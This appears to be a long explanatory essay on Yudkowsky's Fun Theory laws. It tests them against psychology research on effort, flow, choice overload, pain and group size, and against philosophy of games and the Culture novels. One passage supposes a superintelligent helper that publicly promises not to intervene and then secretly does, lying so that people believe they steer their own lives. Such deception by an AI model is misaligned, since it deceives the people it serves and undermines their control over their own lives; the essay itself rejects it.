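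It is hard to say where one's own strength ends. In *High Challenge* Yudkowsky remarked that runners didn't design their leg muscles, so a race between robot cars is a purer contest between the cars' designers than a footrace is between runners. Readers pointed out that the designers didn't design their brains either. He answered that he had written "purer", not "pure", which makes living by one's own strength a matter of degree. That seems the only workable reading, since a strict version of law 10 would keep an astronomer from using a telescope until she could grind its lens, and would probably leave her with less to do.

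### Do people want difficulty?

The usual psychological support for the third law comes from research on flow, a state of absorption in which people lose track of time. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, the psychologist who named it, signalled people at random moments and asked what they were doing and how they felt. They reported a lot of enjoyment during demanding activities, and he concluded that flow depends on a balance between challenge and skill. A 2015 meta-analysis of 28 studies by Carlton Fong, Diana Zaleski and Jennifer Leach found a moderate positive relationship between that balance and flow. Clear goals and a sense of control were also associated with flow. These correlations don't establish which causes which, since people who already enjoy a task may be more inclined to call its difficulty about right. The effect of challenge also differed in both size and direction among 208 talented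 teenagers whom Giovanni Moneta and Csikszentmihalyi followed for a week in the 1990s.

Experiments with an online arithmetic game are less encouraging. Researchers varied its difficulty for about 10,000 players and then for about 70,000, and in nearly every condition people played longer when the game was easier. Players also learned most slowly from the versions they played longest. Yet Scientific American points out that games such as *Super Meat Boy* and *Flappy Bird* became addictive because they are extremely hard. Presumably the people who seek out such games want to be good at them, while many visitors to an arithmetic site only want to pass a few minutes. Playing time is also a poor measure of how glad people are afterwards that they played.

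Effort mostly feels bad. In 2024 Louise David, Eliana Vassena and Erik Bijleveld combined 170 studies with 4,670 participants and found that the more mental effort people reported, the more frustration, irritation and stress they also reported. This held across nearly all the groups and tasks studied. Effort may still be worth having, since people can value things that are unpleasant while they last. Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely found in 2012 that people who had assembled a plain IKEA storage box would pay $0.78 for it on average, against $0.48 for people who had only inspected a finished one. The labour added value only when people completed the task. When the researchers stopped some builders two steps before the end, those builders offered $0.59, while builders who finished offered $1.46.

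People can also learn to seek effort. In experiments that Georgia Clay and colleagues published in 2022, with 121 people in a laboratory and 1,457 online, some participants received rewards that depended on how hard they had worked. They later chose harder arithmetic problems than the others, although they knew that nobody would pay them. So a taste for difficulty depends partly on what a society has rewarded. People who grow up in a world where machines do everything may never acquire it, and would then see little reason to keep difficulty. Yudkowsky's test, which asks whether readers would want such a life on reflection, could therefore give a different answer in a century than it does now.

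This evidence supports the third law only with qualifications. It suggests that people value difficulty when they have a clear goal, some control and a real chance of finishing. Difficulty without those conditions is roughly what Yudkowsky meant by drudgery.

### The grasshopper's utopia

The philosopher Bernard Suits had considered a world without necessary work thirty years earlier, in *The Grasshopper: Games, Life and Utopia* (1978). Its hero is the grasshopper of Aesop's fable, who would rather die than work. Suits thought that anyone playing a game pursues a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal, so a golfer may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in. The golfer accepts the rules only because they make the activity possible. Suits summarized playing a game as "the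 voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

In Suits's utopia, people can have any object by thinking of it, and they have no psychological troubles. Work would be pointless, so he argued that only playing games would remain. A bored man who wants to build a house by hand is playing a game, because he could have had the house at once. So is a scientist working on a question that computers have already answered. Suits concluded that playing games is the ideal of existence, because it is what people would choose if nothing forced them to do anything.

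Thomas Hurka argues in "Games and the Good" (2006) that such a life could be good because achieving something difficult is good in itself. He compares achievement to knowledge. Knowing a law of physics is worth more than knowing the number of grains of sand on a beach, because the law explains and connects many other facts. The parts of a difficult achievement depend on one another in a similar way. A chess player wins by choosing moves that serve smaller aims, which serve larger ones, and much of the difficulty lies in coordinating them. The final position on the board has no value of its own, so all the value is in how she reached it.

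Hurka's account gives another reason to worry about Peer, the man who carved 162,329 table legs. Yudkowsky objected that Peer learned nothing from the latest leg. Hurka could add that carving it can hardly have been difficult by then, and that one leg does not contribute to the next. But Hurka and Yudkowsky would disagree about other cases. Reciting 50,000 digits of pi from memory is very difficult and teaches almost nothing, so it has some value on Hurka's view but very little under the law of novelty.

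### Is chosen difficulty fake?

A reader of *High Challenge* asked why the journey needs a destination. If a goal really mattered, he wrote, we would surely get "our AI buddies" to achieve it while he went off and did the fun part. His question raises a dilemma. It seems wrong to let a slow and clumsy person pursue a goal that matters when a machine could achieve it today, but working toward a goal that doesn't matter looks like make-believe.

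The history of climbing suggests that chosen difficulty can be real. The blog Educated Guesswork applies the definition of games that the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen takes from Suits, and concludes that the first ascent of Everest was not a game because the challenge then was to reach the top by any means. Rock climbers eventually found that they could get up almost any face with enough time and drilled bolts. Many of them then stopped using bolts for support and used ropes only to catch a fall, and in 2017 Alex Honnold climbed the Freerider route on El Capitan with no rope. Technology had removed the old difficulty, and climbers agreed on a new one. Honnold could have reached the top by helicopter, but having that option made the climb no easier or safer.

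Chess is a gentler example. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and people still play, mostly without feeling that machines have spoiled the game. That may be partly because chess is a small part of their lives. Nobody has yet lived a whole life in which every task was optional because a machine could do it better.

Difficulty that people choose for themselves doesn't matter to anyone else. A player of online games, commenting on *High Challenge*, said he stopped enjoying them when he noticed that an extraordinarily efficient method is called an invention in the real world and cheating in a game. Suits ends his book with this worry. The Grasshopper has a vision in which the people of his utopia decide that their lives are not worth living if they are only games. They begin to believe that handmade houses are better than the computers' houses and that old scientific problems need solving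 again. They persuade others, outlaw the computers, and eventually everyone believes that carpentry and science are necessary for survival.

But the dilemma leaves out goals that matter and that a machine cannot achieve on someone's behalf. If I want to understand why a theorem is true, a machine that proves it at once has not given me what I wanted. It could explain the proof to me, and well, but I would still have to follow the explanation. The same goes for becoming patient or learning to play the violin. These are goals about what a person becomes, and laws 10 and 11 are mostly about them. The difficulty is not there because of an arbitrary rule, so Suits's definition does not fit, and only a technology that wrote new abilities directly into brains could remove it. (Whether people should use one is a question about redesigning minds.)

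A shortcut that is always available can spoil a challenge even for people who refuse to take it, which is a problem of control over one's own life. Even without a shortcut, removing effort can remove more than anyone intended. *Fun Theory in EverQuest* applies the third law to two online games and criticizes the later one, *World of Warcraft*, for eliminating the work in *EverQuest* and with it much of what made the game worth playing.

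### Wind on the face and consequences that last

Yudkowsky thought a life full of difficult games could still be missing something. One problem is that present work uses so little of the body. *Sensual Experience* (21 December 2008) compares running from a tiger across the savanna with pressing the W key while a picture of a tiger bounds after you. Running fills the whole field of vision with motion and uses the sense of balance, the muscles and the skin. He thought the difference lay in how much more of the brain this involves, not in whether the tiger is real. He considered programming the closest people had come to "playing with the raw stuff of creation", but he felt no wind on his face when he got a program to work.

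Under Law 6, people should live in a world that fully engages their senses, bodies and brains. Either the world could be more like the savanna than a windowless office, or people could have bodies and brains with new senses suited to new work. Yudkowsky recalled a paralysed patient who learned to move a computer cursor through an implant in his brain. At first the man tried to move his arm, and the cursor jerked about. Later, when somebody asked what moving the cursor felt like, he said that it didn't feel like anything, and that he simply moved it as he once moved a finger.

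The amount of brain in use is a poor guide to how good an experience is, which weakens the argument. Yudkowsky himself doubted that a random moment on a motorcycle feels better than finding a bug on the twelfth attempt. The senses can also make dull things too absorbing. He guessed that some people have eaten 162,329 potato chips because chips taste good, even though they offer less novelty than a table leg. Law 6 is therefore more convincing as a warning against lives spent entirely at a desk than as a condition that every good activity must meet.

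The other problem with games is that nothing that happens in them affects the rest of your life once you stop playing. Some video games had moved Yudkowsky to tears, but he thought saving an imaginary world was a weaker triumph than significantly helping one real person. An endless supply of difficult, novel and beautiful games would still be a life of disconnected episodes, and he expected people living it to feel little about anything. Law 12 therefore requires long-term consequences. Law 7 repeats the self-help writer Timothy Ferriss's advice that the opposite of happiness is boredom, so people should ask what would excite them.

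Yudkowsky attributed the weak feelings to evolution. Strong emotions attach to events that mattered for our ancestors' survival and reproduction, such as falling in love or having a child chased by a tiger. Filling in a form at the office may greatly affect a person's income, but office forms did not exist when those emotions evolved. He suggested that people could close this gap between importance and feeling by changing either the office or the emotions, but that it would be a mistake to attach strong emotions to things like isolated games merely because they are easy to supply.

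Players objected that games do have consequences. One still brooded over irrational decisions in recorded matches from years before. A commenter on *31 Laws of Fun* wrote that players can discuss games, learn from them, and compete or cooperate in them, so one game carries over into another. This is a good objection to the example, but it doesn't refute the law. When games have lasting effects, it is usually because the same people meet again and remember what happened. A guild that plays together for ten years has a history, and its members can let one another down. Such consequences depend more on other people than on whether the tiger is real.

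### How much pain?

People who face real difficulty will sometimes fail, and failing hurts. *Serious Stories* (8 January 2009) starts from an argument Yudkowsky disliked, that a good life must contain a little pain. According to this argument, a world where nothing goes wrong contains no stories worth reading, and nobody would want to live in a world they would not want to read about. He doubted that a world must be worth reading about to be worth living in, since most people have gone a long time without assassins shooting at them and their lives seem no emptier for it.

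Yudkowsky still wanted to know why great stories are so often tragedies. Perhaps a story needs only striving, and writers use pain because it is the easiest way to make characters strive. Or perhaps happiness is too mild compared with pain. A novice can cause agony with one kick, while even a skilled lover would need hours to produce equally intense pleasure, if he could do it at all. Yudkowsky cited the finding that losing something hurts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as gaining it pleases, and noted that the gap between torture and sex is far larger. If this second explanation is right, people prefer sad stories because of a defect in how they feel pleasure, and the preference is no evidence that they need sorrow.

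One remedy is to abolish suffering. David Pearce, a British philosopher, argues in *The Hedonistic Imperative* that genetic engineering and nanotechnology could replace pain with "gradients of bliss", so that people would be guided by feeling more or less wonderful. Yudkowsky thought this was very probably feasible. He noted that people born unable to feel pain have to check themselves for cuts and burns, but he had never heard of them finding ordinary low pleasure unbearable, as they should if removing pain only made the mildest pleasures feel as bad as pain.

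A later case fits his guess. In 2019 doctors described Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher who has felt almost no pain in her life because of a rare genetic change. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She also burns herself without noticing until she smells it, and complains of a bad memory. One woman cannot show how a whole society of people like her would fare, especially since everyone around her could still feel pain and take care accordingly. But her case is evidence against the claim that someone who hardly suffers must have a shallow life.

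The alternative is law 24, which Yudkowsky called "the path of courage". People would keep the pain that makes them pull a hand out of the fire, but lose the kind that destroys a mind. Penalties would be proportionate to mistakes. Touching a hot stove might give you a blister, but glancing away from the road for two seconds would not put you in a wheelchair for life. Pleasure would also become more abundant and people stronger, so the remaining pain would frighten them less.

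Some readers sided with Pearce against this. One said that even the warning pain is unnecessary if medicine can regrow the finger. Another thought the worst thing about pain is that it is "pushy" and will not fade into the background, which suggests keeping the signal and letting people switch it off once they have noticed it. Both proposals seem reasonable for burns. They are harder to accept for the other pain on Yudkowsky's list, the remorse that makes you realize you should not have put your friend's finger in the fire. Someone who could switch off remorse as soon as he had learned from it would seem to care less about his friend.

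Yudkowsky preferred the path of courage, but he suspected he might do so only because it was the smaller change. A child who grew up without cancer or slavery would not think the world had already changed enough, and might want to remove the pain of broken hearts next. He ended the essay by asking whether there was any point in delaying that last step, and answered "I don't know". So law 24 does not fix an amount of pain, and each generation could reduce it further without breaking the law.

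### Other minds

Much of the difficulty that people value comes from dealing with other people. In *Sympathetic Minds* (19 January 2009), Yudkowsky argued that brains are too complicated to figure out from the outside, as we would a car, so people understand each other by using their own brains as models and imagining what they would feel or do in the other's place. This is empathy. In sympathy, we also come to feel some of what we think the other person feels, and then we want things to go well for them.

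He began the essay with mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another perform the same act. Researchers have recorded them directly in monkeys. In *A Skeptic Considers the Hype over Brain Cells Linked to Complex Behavior*, the neurologist Robert Burton (2013) objected that these cells do not give the deep insight into other people's intentions that some researchers have claimed. Yudkowsky's point about the good life depends only on the fact that people share one another's feelings, whatever the mechanism.

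From this he drew law 21, that reducing people's need to deal with one another makes life simpler and is a step in the wrong direction. *Interpersonal Entanglement* (20 January 2009) applies the law to a remark from an online chat, that living in a volcano lair with "catgirls" would be a vast improvement for most of humanity. Yudkowsky had no objection to the lair, but he opposed catgirls, by which he meant artificial lovers of either sex that have no consciousness. Love combines the difficulties of friendship, negotiation and rivalry with sympathy for the other person, and he argued that if people sought that pleasure from something made to please them, the most complicated enjoyable thing humans do would disappear.

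Several readers thought he had chosen too easy a target. One said that a well-designed partner need not be simple, any more than a chess computer is an easy opponent, and might offer a more interesting relationship than any human could. That would answer the argument from complexity but not the argument from sympathy, because the human would be moved by feelings that the unconscious partner did not have. Another reader asked whether an unconscious lover or involuntary celibacy was worse for people who cannot find a partner. Someone answered that both were pretty bad and celibacy perhaps worse, and another reader replied that only a person who was doing well would see so little difference. Others proposed better matchmaking.

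Yudkowsky agreed that there was a problem to solve and thought it was statistical. He argued that evolution gave men and women conflicting interests, so most men are not what most women would prefer, and vice versa. He pictured men withdrawing to one side of the galaxy with their catgirls and women to the other with their catboys. His Law 22 is to nudge the distributions of men and women closer together, and he was willing to bet that a few small psychological changes would remove 90% of the needless frustration.

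These were the most disputed claims in the essay, and readers argued at length about whether men or women have the harder time. The differences are real but smaller than the essay suggests. In 2022 Julius Frankenbach and colleagues combined 211 studies of sex drive with more than 620,000 participants and found that men's was stronger on average by 0.69 standard deviations. If both sexes vary equally around their averages, a randomly chosen man would have a stronger drive than a randomly chosen woman about 69 times in 100. Yudkowsky's other evidence was a quick search that seemed to confirm that gay and lesbian couples are happier than heterosexual ones. Lawrence Kurdek compared such couples in 2004 and found no difference on half of his measures. On the rest, the gay and lesbian couples mostly functioned better, but only the heterosexual couples had children, which might explain the result.

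The diagnosis also assumes that unhappy couples are badly matched in their traits. In a 2020 study of 11,196 couples, Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and colleagues found that what people said about the relationship itself, such as how appreciated they felt, explained up to 45% of the variation in relationship quality, while facts about the individual explained up to 21%. This suggests that changing the distribution of traits may help less than Yudkowsky expected, and that helping couples treat each other well might help more.

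Artificial companions already exist, and the Yale Review's *My AI Boyfriend* reports that the Chinese government has banned them from having "design goals of replacing social interaction" because it worries about falling birth rates. The ban is close to law 21, though the reason for it is different. Yudkowsky wanted humanity to stay together for the near future, but he concluded that he couldn't argue that this wish should be binding on someone who doesn't share it.

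### Fifty people or six billion

If people should need one another, the next question is how many others a person can matter to. In *Dunbar's Function* (31 December 2008), Yudkowsky argued that people are unhappy partly because they compete with six billion others. Human ancestors lived in bands of around 50, where a person could be the best at something and argue the band out of a bad decision. Now the media show people the richest and prettiest strangers as though they lived next door, and almost nobody knows the president personally. In Laws 15 and 16 he calls for both problems to be remedied.

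The title refers to the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who in the early 1990s plotted average group size against the relative size of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, for 38 groups of related primate species. Extending the line to humans gave about 148 people, with a 95% interval of roughly 100 to 230. In 2021 Patrik Lindenfors, Andreas Wartel and Johan Lind repeated the analysis with newer data and methods that account for similarities between related species. One method gave averages between 69 and 109, with an interval of 4 to 520, and the other gave averages between 16 and 42, with an interval of 2 to 336. They concluded that nobody can derive a limit on human group size this way.

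Yudkowsky's laws do not depend on an exact number, since six billion is outside all of these intervals. But after the reanalysis, a planner has no scientific basis for building villages of 150. Small groups may not end the envy either. Erzo Luttmer found in 2005 that Americans with the same income were less happy where their neighbours earned more, which suggests that people compare themselves with those nearby as well as with the stars on television, and in a band of 50 the least gifted member meets the others every day. Having many different things to be good at might help. For one person in every 50 to be the best at something, six billion people would need 120 million specialities. Yudkowsky hoped that growing minds would be able to keep track of more and more people, until there might be a single real community.

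### Something outside oneself

Law 30 concerns what people in such a community would care about. In *Higher Purpose* (23 January 2009), Yudkowsky observed that people with a purpose in life report greater well-being, but that choosing a purpose in order to feel better keeps a person's attention on himself. An altruist today sees millions of people in desperate danger, but in a good future, he said, altruists "will run low on victims to be rescued", and it would be monstrous to keep some victims for the altruists' benefit.

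He expected people to go on caring about friends and family, truth and freedom, and common projects. A sceptic can ask again whether a machine would serve all of these better. A machine may well be better at discovering truth, but friends often want a particular person to do something. A machine might know better than a man's brother what to say to him after a death, but he may still want his brother to come. The brother will find the visit difficult, and he can't hand it over to someone else or treat it as a game. But the visit matters only as long as people want each other. If the man had come to prefer a companion made to suit him, he would not have called his brother, so law 30 depends on law 21 more than Yudkowsky mentioned.

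## How can people steer their own lives beside something far more capable?

A man with good friends and hard, worthwhile work could still have very little say in how his life turns out. A helper that foresaw everything he would do, and cared where he ended up, could decide the outcome in advance while he went on making plans. Law 13 in Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* is that citizens should not be "the pawns of more powerful gods, still less their sculpted material". The problem is difficult because such a helper might want only what is good for the man, and might get it for him.

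### Precedent and help

Yudkowsky found a model for an answer in the law. In *Free to Optimize* (January 2009), he wrote that he had long mistaken stare decisis, the principle that courts follow earlier decisions, for reverence for the past. His Orthodox Jewish schooling had assumed that medieval rabbis would always be wiser than modern ones, and he saw no more sense in binding judges to old rulings than in binding engineers to old designs. He was shocked to learn the usual justification, which is that people can sign a contract or choose how to behave only if they can tell what the law will do about it. "The purpose of law is not to make the world perfect," he wrote, and a judge who follows precedent may pass up a better result in the case before him so that everyone else can plan.

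Predictability can mean repeating mistakes, and one reader complained that a system which does this for the sake of consistency should not be called justice. Another thought consistency also improves rulings, because a judge who knows that his ruling will bind later judges has a reason to look for a good rule instead of favouring the party he prefers.

Optimization, as Yudkowsky used the word, means steering the future towards outcomes one ranks highly. Helping someone then means steering their future in roughly the direction they are already steering it. Human helpers cannot foresee most consequences, so they steer loosely and leave the person plenty to do. Something far more intelligent could help so effectively that the person's own choices no longer affected the outcome. Or the person could trust the help so completely that they stopped trying. Some heirs to a hundred million dollars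 stop trying, although their choices still have their full effect.

A helper might try to avoid the second danger by saying it will not step in when things go wrong, and then stepping in anyway. Yudkowsky remarked that this had not worked well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the American central bank, presumably because banks had come to expect a rescue. A superintelligence might lie more convincingly, but Yudkowsky did not want it to, because he wanted to steer his own life and a successful lie would only make him believe he did. The philosopher Toby Ord asked whether this meant two people in the same brain state could be having different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky said yes. In his sense of the word, a man in love with a real woman has more fun than a man in love with an unconscious puppet, even if neither could tell the difference. Ord thought this was a theory of the good life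 with a misleading name, and that description fits the whole series.

Yudkowsky also cited a claim, while doubting its source, that animals prefer rewarding themselves to being rewarded by a caretaker. Experiments support something similar. In 1963 Glen Jensen reported that rats would often press a lever for food even with a dish of the same food beside them. Later experimenters saw similar behaviour in many species, though hungry animals do it less. Ian Inglis, Björn Forkman and John Lazarus argued in 1997 that the animals are learning where else they can get food in case the dish runs out. If they are right, this behaviour is weak evidence that anyone values independence for its own sake.

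### The AI that gives you $250

Suppose that an extremely powerful AI forecasts that you will earn $999,750 if it leaves you alone. It wants you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250 and goes away. You earn the rest as you would have anyway. Yudkowsky asked to what extent you had lived by your own strength.

One view is that you made 99.975% of the money. Another is that your effort was an illusion, because if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen it and given you the whole million. A defender of the first view can reply that, physically, the AI gave you $250 and left, so if you had then stopped working, you would have had $250.

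The disagreement comes from Newcomb's Problem. A predictor that is almost never wrong offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it foresaw that you would take only that one, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. Yudkowsky takes only the closed box. Although its contents are already fixed, he reasons that the predictor would have left it empty if he were going to take both. Someone who reasons this way about the boxes should reason the same way about the $250, and treat the size of the gift as varying with his decision to work.

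We can treat each kind of help in the example as a rule that turns what you earn, e, into what you end up with. An AI that tops you up to a million leaves you with $1,000,000 if e is less than that, and with e otherwise. An AI that gives everyone a flat million leaves you with $1,000,000 + e.

| You earn | Top-up to $1,000,000 | Flat gift of $250 | Flat gift of $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $250 | $1,000,000 |
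| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,250 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,250 | $2,200,000 |

If you earn $999,750, a top-up to $1 million and a flat gift of $250 both give you $250. They differ only in what would have happened if you had earned something else. Under the top-up, earning an extra dollar leaves you no richer until you pass a million, while with a flat gift of any size it always leaves you a dollar richer. This is why, on Yudkowsky's second view, an AI that gave you a flat million would interfere with your life less than one that topped you up by $250, even though the million is 4,000 times as much.

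The same reading explains why human help rarely has this effect. Suppose a helper foresees a share s of any change in your earnings. If you earn a dollar less, the helper gives you s dollars more, so you end up 1 − s dollars worse off. For a superintelligence, s would be close to 1 and your choices would hardly matter, but for a parent, s might be small.

Yudkowsky raised a problem for his own view. If the second AI gave you a flat million because it wanted you to end up with exactly $1,999,750, his view would have to count this as more interference, even though the AI did the same thing. He admitted that this "sounds a bit scary". People would care about the exact reasoning behind the AI's decision, as well as what it did and what happened to them. That seems especially odd from somebody who takes one box in Newcomb's problem because he cares only about what works.

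He replied that some goals, unlike a cure for cancer, are partly about how they are achieved. People who would rather earn a million dollars than receive it feel that way because the process matters to them. A helper should then respect a preference about the process, however inconvenient. He added that decisions do come from reasoning, and that an AI without that particular target would probably not have handed over exactly $250.

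One reader put this more simply, saying that what matters is what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard, not how it reasoned. Another added that the difference in outcomes should be proportional to the difference in your efforts. This deals with the awkward case of an AI aiming at a total of $1,999,750. Had it foreseen that you would earn $500,000, it would have given you $1,499,750, so you would have ended up with the same amount either way. It also makes the preference look much less strange. If a judge would have convicted a defendant whatever the evidence, the defendant has not had a proper trial, even if he is guilty, and we can see why without a theory of the judge's mind.

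Another reader described a man who cares about the result of a vote and rigs up a gun to shoot one of the voters if he votes the wrong way. The voter happens to vote the right way, and someone later finds the gun. The man has clearly wronged the voter, though nothing happened. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew a different lesson from a similar case in 1969, in which one man stands ready to force a second man's decision but never has to, because the second man decides that way on his own. Frankfurt held that the second man is responsible for what he did, although he could not have done anything else. The two views of the $250 may therefore both be right. You did earn nearly all the money and can take the credit for it, but below a million you had no power to change how much you ended up with, and Law 13 is about that power.

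The flat million does nothing about the second danger, since a person who has a million dollars has less reason to work. Readers noticed that welfare payments raise the same problem. One wanted fixed rules about who gets how much, with no official deciding whether more money would encourage him to be idle. Another proposed an unconditional income for everyone, which is a flat gift, whereas a benefit that falls by a dollar for each dollar earned is a top-up. Between 2020 and 2023, Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month regardless of what they earned. The recipients worked a little over an hour a week less than people who received $50 a month. The effect was small, but the payments were due to stop after three years and were too small to retire on.

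### Rules that are the same for everyone

Yudkowsky expected people to pray to anything that resembled a god. They do not pray for gravity to make an exception for their airplanes, because they know how gravity works and that it does not adjust to anyone's needs. They learn to use it instead. He proposed that a powerful AI might help people by giving them a world with better rules and then not meddling. The rules would be stable, the same for everyone, and simple enough that people could use them together to improve their futures, as they use gravity. For example, in a world where no accident could take off anyone's legs, everybody would be safer without having to ask. Yudkowsky did not claim that this was the best form of help, only that any alternative ought to be at least as good.

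Yudkowsky didn't spell out why the rules should be the same for everyone, but the requirement limits how much an AI could control people through them. An AI that could forecast billions of lives might choose rules that made each life come out exactly as it wished, and then the rules would be choreography too. Short rules that apply to everyone make this impossible. He suggested that one person should be able to read the whole law in a month, with eight hours of sleep a night. A very determined reader might get through 7 million words in that time, or about 340 million yes-or-no choices if we count eight for each character. Even if the AI picked every letter with particular people in mind, it would have only about one choice for every 18 people in a population of six billion. The AI could still affect what happens to people on average, or arrange the lives of a few.

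Some evidence suggests that predictability alone does people good. In the 1970s Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit residents of a retirement home. Some residents decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted, some only knew the times in advance, and some received visitors without warning. The residents who knew the times did about as well as those who decided them, and both did better than the others. The evidence is weak because each group had only ten people, and it concerns health and mood, which are not what Yudkowsky meant by steering. A follow-up found that the residents who had benefited got worse after the visits stopped, so having good rules and then losing them may be worse than never having them.

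Good rules may be too complicated for people to understand. One reader argued that the improvements people want concern things like injury and fairness, which are easy to name but very hard to define. Applying rules about such things would take something like intelligence, so people could end up in a world controlled by an alien mind, though a fairly friendly one. He thought it might be better for the rules to behave like a person, because human brains are good at predicting people. Yudkowsky answered that "simple" means simple to humans. A judge's reasoning is far more complex than the equations of electromagnetism, but people predict judges more easily because they can reason in the same way. Another reader added that a complicated process can produce rules that are easy to follow, and that anything with a good understanding of people could aim to make its rules easy to understand.

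Yudkowsky thought modern legal systems failed almost completely to provide knowable rules, since nobody can know all the regulations. When a reader claimed that the ideal tax code would fit on about a page, others asked him how he would define income, or a charity. One argued that a law can be precise or easy for ordinary people to read, but not both. Medieval Icelanders had an official who recited a third of the law from memory every year, which limited its length, but their society was much simpler to govern.

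Some people would dislike even perfect rules. One reader said he would lose all motivation to work if he knew somebody had made the world easier for him, and that he wanted fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme an AI had dreamed up. People already live under physical laws they did not choose, though nobody designed those to suit them. This complaint would be weaker if communities could choose their own rules or later generations could revise them, but then the rules would be less stable.

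### Minds above and Minds beside

Stable rules would not help people much if something vastly superior also played by them. Yudkowsky's example was the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels, which many people consider the genre's most attractive utopia. Banks's *A few notes on The Culture* describes a civilisation formed by seven or eight humanoid species, some of which banded together in space about nine thousand years ago to escape the power of states and companies. Its people are beautiful and healthy, have no use for money, can release pleasant drugs from glands in their brains, and usually choose to die after about four centuries. Artificial superintelligences called Minds run the large ships and settlements. In the first novel, *Consider Phlebas*, the only desire the Culture cannot satisfy from its own resources is "the urge not to feel useless", so it interferes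 in less advanced civilisations for their own good.

The Culture breaks several of the laws already described. Its people play very complicated games that have no lasting consequences, ask a Mind for whatever they want, and never grow into Minds themselves. Yudkowsky's main complaint in *Amputation of Destiny* (December 2008) was the one he had about Narnia. In C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, Aslan, a talking lion, has already mustered an army when four children arrive, and he is the one who overthrows the White Witch. Yudkowsky thought the story would make more sense without him. He asked readers whether they wouldn't prefer a Culture with all the same wealth, health and freedom but no Minds.

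He expected fellow technology enthusiasts to accuse him of being too small-souled to bear anyone better than himself. But he already believed that the universe has room for vast numbers of greater minds, and he hoped that people would grow into Minds in time. He objected to having such beings on the same playing field while people were trying to make something of their lives. Law 14 therefore allows either keeping the superior beings well away from people's own pursuits or changing people so that they don't mind being unnecessary.

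The board game Go has given a small preview. Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that even if he became number one, there was an entity he could not defeat. But Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players and found that their play became both better and more original after superhuman programs appeared. AlphaGo had no feelings and did not interfere with anybody's career, so Lee's disappointment suggests that a machine can overshadow people without being conscious or meddlesome. The other players, however, still had tournaments that only humans could enter, which is roughly what law 14 recommends.

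Yudkowsky had a separate reason for wanting the first superintelligence to lack consciousness. He thought creating a new kind of conscious mind was an enormous act that nobody could undo, since the mind would then have interests of its own. He also thought this was probably avoidable. An AI that predicts people in great detail might simulate them so well that the simulations are conscious, and preventing this requires a reliable test for computations that are definitely not people. He suspected that building an AI without consciousness would be easier than finding such a test, though he admitted he was somewhat confused about the subject.

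With an unconscious AI, people could also grow more intelligent at a rate that suited them and later decide for themselves what other minds should exist. New people might start out as Minds, or have emotions that did not make them feel overshadowed. Yudkowsky didn't want to create, on his own authority, a conscious superintelligence whose existence might already mean that humanity had handed the future to a successor. He said he did not want to begin the future by stepping on the faces of the six billion people then alive, even if some thought this showed too much concern for them.

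A reader pointed out that this might postpone the problem only briefly. Among six billion people, somebody will want to become a Mind at once, and will then overshadow everybody else. The AI could limit how fast people grow, but it would be odd to hold one person back because the others are not ready for her, and this would be the sort of interference with individual lives that law 13 opposes. Yudkowsky's essay does not answer this objection. A speed limit for everyone would at least be stable, but it would restrict her far more than people content to grow slowly.

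Other readers defended the Minds. One argued that the Culture needs them to stop people who seek glory through conquest, and that Banks's novels contain a few humans who always make the right decision and whom the Minds respect. He also cited the economics of trade, in which a country that is worse at making everything still has something worth selling. Another reader replied that if a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year and a human can make one of either, trade gives the human a use only while nobody can turn the resources that support her into another Mind. In any case, people who want to matter would take little comfort from being worth slightly more than their upkeep. Yudkowsky likewise saw little comfort in good works that a Mind could do better in a moment, and concluded that if a life needs good works to justify it, the life itself should change.

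### When more options make things worse

A machine that neither competed with people nor steered them could still offer them options, and under Law 17, more options don't always help. Adding a worse option Y is harmless to someone who has chosen X only if they can tell, without effort, that Y is worse. A reader pointed out that a blind choice between a lady and a tiger is better than a blind choice between a lady and two tigers. Considering options also takes effort, and Yudkowsky joked in *Harmful Options* (December 2008) that anyone could write an invincible chess program in one line if its only legal move were the winning one.

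He thought that having more options could also make people less happy. For this he relied on the psychologist Barry Schwartz's book *The Paradox of Choice*, which he had not read, though he knew some of the research behind it. Someone who chooses one dessert from a menu of two gives up one other dessert, but someone who chooses from a menu of fourteen gives up thirteen, and people feel losses more strongly than gains. Comparison also makes people less satisfied with what they choose. A luxury car that would have looked wonderful beside an ordinary saloon looks worse beside a Ferrari, which is faster, and a Prius, which uses less fuel.

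In the best-known experiment, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop and offered either 24 jams or 6. With 24 jams on display, 60% of passing shoppers stopped, but only 3% of those who stopped bought jam. With 6 on display, only 40% stopped, but 30% of those bought jam. The experiment became the standard example of choice overload, in which people choose worse, or not at all, because they have more to choose from.

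Later evidence was much less clear, and some direct replications failed. In 2009 a reader of Yudkowsky's essay noted that the effect did not look robust. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 63 experiments and found an average effect of practically zero, though results varied a lot between experiments. In 2015 Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman analysed 99 experimental results and concluded that overload is more likely when the decision is difficult (because time is short, for example), when the options are hard to compare, when people are unsure what they want, or when they are not really trying to reach a decision.

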